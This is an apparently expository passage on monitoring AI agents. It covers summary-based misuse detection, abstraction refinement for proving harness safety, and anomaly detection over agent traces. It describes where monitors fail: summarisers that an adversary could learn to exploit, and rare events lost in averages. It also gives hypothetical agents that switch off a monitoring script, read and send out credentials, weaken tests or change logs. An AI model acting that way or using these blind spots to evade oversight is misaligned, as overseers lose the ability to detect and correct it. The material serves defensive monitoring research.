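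Averages over steps have the same weakness. A recovered program for BattleSnake that picks the wrong move in one state out of 200 has an action distance of 0.005. If the learner's starting program had a distance of 0.7, the recovered program has closed 99.3% of that distance and counts as near-perfect. It gets the same score whether the wrong move makes no difference or turns the snake straight back, which usually makes it collide with itself.

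Reading the most unusual runs in each cluster can reveal a serious event, but only if the features used for clustering give that event enough weight. If the features are the shares of each command type, one deletion in a run of 300 commands barely changes them. It is safer to count serious events in every run before clustering, then report the worst run in each cluster alongside the typical one. It also helps to check transitions that occurred only once before the method removes them.

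### Behaviour that has no label

An observer can split a label only after thinking of the distinction, and sometimes nobody has thought of it. Bui and colleagues gave their system policies for walking to each destination in the laboratory, and added a "walk-around" policy for people with no destination. The added policy let the system recognise that a second person was just walking around.

Without that policy, the system would have had to explain his path as a trip to a particular place. Suppose the path had a probability of four in a billion under "go to the printer" and one in a billion under "go to the server". If these were the only two candidates and started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would give "go to the printer" a probability of 80%. The rule only compares the candidates with each other, so it can give a high probability to a policy that explains the path poorly. If "walk around"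 were added as an equally likely candidate and gave the same path a probability of one in a million, it would get 99.5%.

Many labelling schemes, including Transect's, allow a judge model to answer "none of the above". This helps if the judge uses it, but it may choose the nearest available label instead. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more active approach from Anthropic, in which a model looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Its instructions list the kinds of harm to look for, but also tell it to flag clearly harmful use that the list doesn't cover. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly include.

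Explosives are an easy case, because any capable model can identify them as dangerous. An instruction to look for anything harmful is less likely to catch behaviour whose danger depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, an agent might switch off a script, and the model judging its behaviour might have no information that the script was monitoring the agent.

### What written summaries leave out

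RevengeBench includes a direct test of how much information a written summary loses. In the main set-up, the learner reads raw recordings of the target's games. In the description set-up, the learner gets reports written by GPT-5.4-mini instead of the recordings. GPT-5.4-mini reads a sample of states where the learner's program and the target chose different actions, then describes the rules the target seems to follow, such as thresholds, consistent preferences and responses to particular opponents.

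GPT-5's average action distance, where lower is better, was 0.17 with descriptions and 0.15 in the main set-up. GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.35 with descriptions and 0.23 in the main set-up. Learners in the main set-up could also probe the target, so the table uses the version without probes for a fairer comparison.

| Game | GPT-5, descriptions | GPT-5, recordings | GPT-5.4-mini, descriptions | GPT-5.4-mini, recordings |
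|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Halite | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Poker | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RoboCode | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| RobotRumble | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| **Average** | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Halite is the only reason GPT-5's average distance was almost as low with descriptions as with recordings. Over the other four games, the average was about 0.17 with descriptions and 0.11 with recordings. In RoboCode, the distance doubled with descriptions. An action there is five numbers that set the tank's speed, turning and shot power, and a phrase such as "turns sharply towards the enemy" could fit many values of those numbers.

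In Halite, descriptions gave a lower distance than recordings for all four models tested. Individual scores vary a great deal between runs, and the differences for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps for GPT-5 (0.20 against 0.37) and DeepSeek v4 Pro (0.20 against 0.52), which are roughly 3 and 4.5 standard errors if the 15 targets are independent. One possible reason is that a single Halite action can include commands for hundreds of places on the board, so a model may learn more from a short description of the pattern than from a recording too large for it to read properly.

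So a summary can help a reader who would otherwise be overwhelmed, but it can also remove details that another reader would have used. The test used only one summarising model, and a better one might lose less detail. The test also provides little evidence about rare behaviour, which barely affects an average distance.

Sumers and colleagues' system summarises interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens in a few hundred. Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, using a sample that included real use and testers' attempts at misuse. They rated 96% of the summaries as accurate enough, and 98% as complete enough, to judge whether the use was harmful.

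These are good results for single summaries, but over many interactions some gaps are almost certain. If 2% of summaries lack something important and the errors are independent, a user with 100 interactions has an 87% chance of at least one such summary. The errors may not be independent, however. A summariser that tends to leave out one kind of detail will do so repeatedly, and someone who wants to hide misuse could learn to exploit that. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact prompt private to make such attacks harder.

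### Abstractions that can support a proof

Engineers who verify computer chips also have to simplify systems that are too large to analyse in full. In *model checking*, a program checks every possible run of a system for violations of a rule. The number of states grows so fast with the size of the design that the program usually has to work on an abstraction. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe an abstraction that is safe to use for proofs.

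Let $h$ map each real state to its abstract state, and let $R(s,t)$ mean that the system can move from state $s$ to state $t$. The abstract system can make a move whenever any of the real states behind it can:

$$\hat R(\hat s,\hat t) \iff \text{some } s,t \text{ exist with } h(s)=\hat s,\; h(t)=\hat t \text{ and } R(s,t)$$

Possible starting states work the same way, so every real run has a matching abstract run. If the abstraction never merges states that differ on a fact the safety rule mentions, then any real run that breaks the rule has an abstract match that breaks it too. So if no abstract run breaks the rule, no real run does.

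The argument works only for rules about every run, such as "no run sends the credentials outside". It can't prove that some run will succeed, because the abstract system also allows runs that the real one doesn't. An abstraction that groups all file reads together can't support a proof about credentials, because it breaks the condition about merging by combining states that differ on whether the agent has read the credentials.

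#### Refinement after a false alarm

The extra runs can cause false alarms. Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The rule is that the light always eventually turns red again. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", the change from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", which the abstract light can repeat forever. The model checker then reports a run that breaks the rule, though the real light has no such run.

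The method then repairs the abstraction. It follows the reported run through the real system until no real run matches it, and splits the merged state responsible. Here, it splits "go" back into green and yellow, which removes the false alarm. The model checker then checks the refined abstraction, and the process repeats until it either proves the rule or finds a real violation. Clarke and colleagues prove that the process always ends with one of these results for rules whose violations take the form of a path or a loop. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard, so they use a faster method that finds a good one.

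They applied this to a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two existing versions of their model checker could not handle. After three refinements, the method found a subtle error in the design.

The same approach could apply to a coding agent's harness. Suppose the harness cuts off network access as soon as the agent opens the credentials file, and the observer wants to prove that the agent can never send anything out afterwards. A first abstraction records only whether the agent has opened the file. Its merged state "opened" allows the network to be on or off, so the abstract system includes a run in which the agent opens the file and then sends a message. This run is a false alarm, because the real harness has already cut off the network by then. Splitting "opened" into "opened, network on" and "opened, network off" removes the false alarm, because no run leads to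 "opened, network on".

The proof would hold for every policy, since the model lets the agent try any command at any time, so the observer wouldn't need to infer anything about the agent. But the model of the harness has to include everything the agent could really do. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart in the ExploitGym tests, and if a model of that set-up had left out the shared message board, the proof would have wrongly ruled out communication between them.

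#### Why a learned abstraction is different

An automaton or policy graph learned from transcripts leaves out any behaviour that those transcripts don't contain. If it has no route from "read credentials" to "send message", the agent may be unable to go from one to the other, or may just not have done it yet.

Even 1,000 independent runs without a violation don't rule out a violation rate of about 0.3%, since an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing none. At that rate, a million runs would contain about 3,000 violations. It would take about three million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, and the result would apply only to runs like those in the sample.

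A learned automaton can also combine parts of different runs into runs that never happened, as the automaton for the eight-step trace did. A forbidden run in the automaton therefore doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous, and an agent can be unsafe even if its automaton contains no forbidden runs.

Delgrange and colleagues offer a guarantee that is weaker than a proof but stronger than a clean sample. They assume that the designer knows the map of rooms but not how things move inside each one. For each room, a neural network learns a simplified model and a policy together from simulation. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, the values calculated in the simplified model are close to the true ones. They then show how to extend the guarantees for the separate rooms to the whole plan.

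Such a guarantee can require many simulated runs. To estimate the probability of a collision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an observer needs about 18,400 runs under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent trials. That is practical for a robot in a simulator but expensive for a language-model agent whose runs cost several dollars each. The guarantee also depends on the simulator accurately representing the real environment.

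### Harms that show only in the aggregate

Looking at every detail separately can hide harm too. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The request looks the same in both cases. Ordinary safety classifiers judge one interaction at a time and reduce it to a score, so they are poorly suited to telling the two apart.

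*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* describes a two-stage method. First, a model summarises each interaction, noting what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then read them together and report on the overall pattern, usually for one user at a time. The report breaks down the use by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also rates the level of harm, and this rating determines which reports go to a human reviewer.

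In an invented example, each click request is 1.05 times as likely to come from a click farm as from a tester. No reviewer would act on one such request. But if 200 requests each provide this evidence independently, together they multiply the odds of a click farm by $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The summaries preserve this evidence only if they keep the details that make each request slightly suspicious, such as the button being on an advertisement. If the first stage reduces every request to "clicked a button", the second stage has no such evidence to combine.

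The choice of what to group also matters. A report on one user can't show a click farm spread over 500 accounts. The hierarchical method examines individual users in depth, while Clio, a separate Anthropic system, groups summaries from many users to find broad patterns.

Sumers and colleagues report that the method caught both attempted and actual misuse. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They take this as a sign that existing protections mostly work. It is some evidence of that, but the method may have missed other harms, and the post gives no figure for how many.

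An observer has to combine many ordinary events to detect the click farm, but has to keep one unusual event separate from the rest to detect the read of the credentials file. A monitoring system that describes behaviour at only one level will therefore be weak at detecting one of them.

### Finding what an inferred policy leaves out

The most reliable protection is to decide what the abstraction must preserve before choosing it. Clarke and colleagues automate this with a program that collects every condition in the design or in the rule to be proved. The program initially merges two states only if every condition has the same truth value in both. In one of their examples, two variables can each be 0, 1 or 2, which makes nine states. The conditions are that the first variable is smaller than the second, that the two are equal, and that the second is 2. The nine states can be merged into five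 groups without losing any information about which conditions hold.

For a coding agent, the list might include whether a file holds credentials, whether a message leaves the company's network, whether an edit weakens a test, and whether a command changes the logs. The observer can then refuse to merge two actions or states that differ on any of these points. The list can't be very long, since ten yes-or-no distinctions can multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. It also protects only against dangers that somebody thought of.

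#### Improbable steps

To find the others, the observer can look for steps that the inferred policy makes improbable. The usual measure is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of an action's probability, which splits into two parts when the action has a label:

$$-\log_2 \pi(a \mid s) = -\log_2 P(\ell \mid s) - \log_2 P(a \mid \ell, s)$$

The first part is the surprise of the label, and the second is the surprise of the particular action given the label. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.3 to a file read and, given a file read, probability 1 in 200 to reading the credentials. The label then contributes only 1.7 bits of surprise and the choice of file another 7.6, so an observer who checks only the labels will see nothing odd.

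But rare actions can be harmless. If an agent reads 500 project files equally often, opening any one of them contributes 9 bits, more than opening the credentials file. Flagging surprising files would therefore bury the credentials file among harmless ones. Grouping the files by sensitivity first avoids this, so the search for unexpected behaviour still benefits from a good list of distinctions.

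If an observer fits a policy to traces that contain a harmful habit, the habit won't be surprising under that policy. For example, if an agent opens the credentials in every run, the policy will predict that it opens them. To notice the habit, the observer needs to compare the traces with others, such as runs that a person has checked or runs of other agents on the same tasks.

In *Activity Recognition and Abnormality Detection with the Switching Hidden Semi-Markov Model*, Duong, Bui and colleagues (2005) built a model of normal behaviour so that a system could watch over an elderly person at home and alert a carer if something seemed wrong. Four cameras followed a person's position in a kitchen divided into 28 squares. The upper level of the model represents activities such as making breakfast and washing dishes, and the lower level represents time spent in particular places, such as at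 the stove.

The researchers trained the model on 40 recordings of a normal morning routine, without labels or marked boundaries. They gave it the number of activities and the squares each one used. They then tested it on 40 more normal recordings and 18 abnormal ones, in which the person spent too little or too much time somewhere.

How the model represents time matters. In a standard hidden Markov model, the chance that the person leaves the current state is the same at every step, so durations follow a geometric distribution, in which the shortest stay is always the most likely. Duong and colleagues instead let a stay pass through several hidden phases, each with its own chance of ending. The table compares the two models for a stay at the stove averaging 12 seconds, with invented settings of one reading per second and four equal phases.

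| Length of stay | One phase | Four phases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds or less | 23% | 0% |
| 36 seconds or more | 4.8% | 0.07% |

With one phase, about one visit in 21 lasts three times as long as usual, which is too common to justify an alarm. With four phases, about one in 1,500 does. Duong and colleagues report that their model detected abnormal durations better than either a two-level model without realistic durations or a one-level model with durations.

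An observer of coding agents could use the same method on routines. If "test" normally takes three to six commands, one that takes 40 is worth checking, even if the record doesn't show what happened inside it. This would only help detect hidden events that noticeably change a routine's length, and the agent that switches a monitoring script off and on again adds just two commands. The abnormalities in the kitchen experiment were also staged, and all were of the one kind the model was built to detect, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a model would handle something nobody had planned for.

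#### Links back to the record

A flagged step is useful only if someone can find out what the agent did. Transect's labels and the reports in Anthropic's system have links for this purpose. When a reviewer at Anthropic agreed that a report suggested misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample matters because a reviewer can use citations to check what is in a report, but not to find what is missing from it.

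Sumers and colleagues describe this closer reading as happening only after a report had raised concern, so it is better at catching false alarms than missed harm. If a user's report looked harmless, nobody may have checked any of that user's interactions. To look for omissions, the observer would have to sample material that no label flagged and no summary cited. If a person reads 300 such turns at random and finds nothing serious, the rate of serious events in that material is probably below 1%. That would rule out a common problem, but the material could still contain credentials reads like those in the first example, which made up one in every 200 reads.
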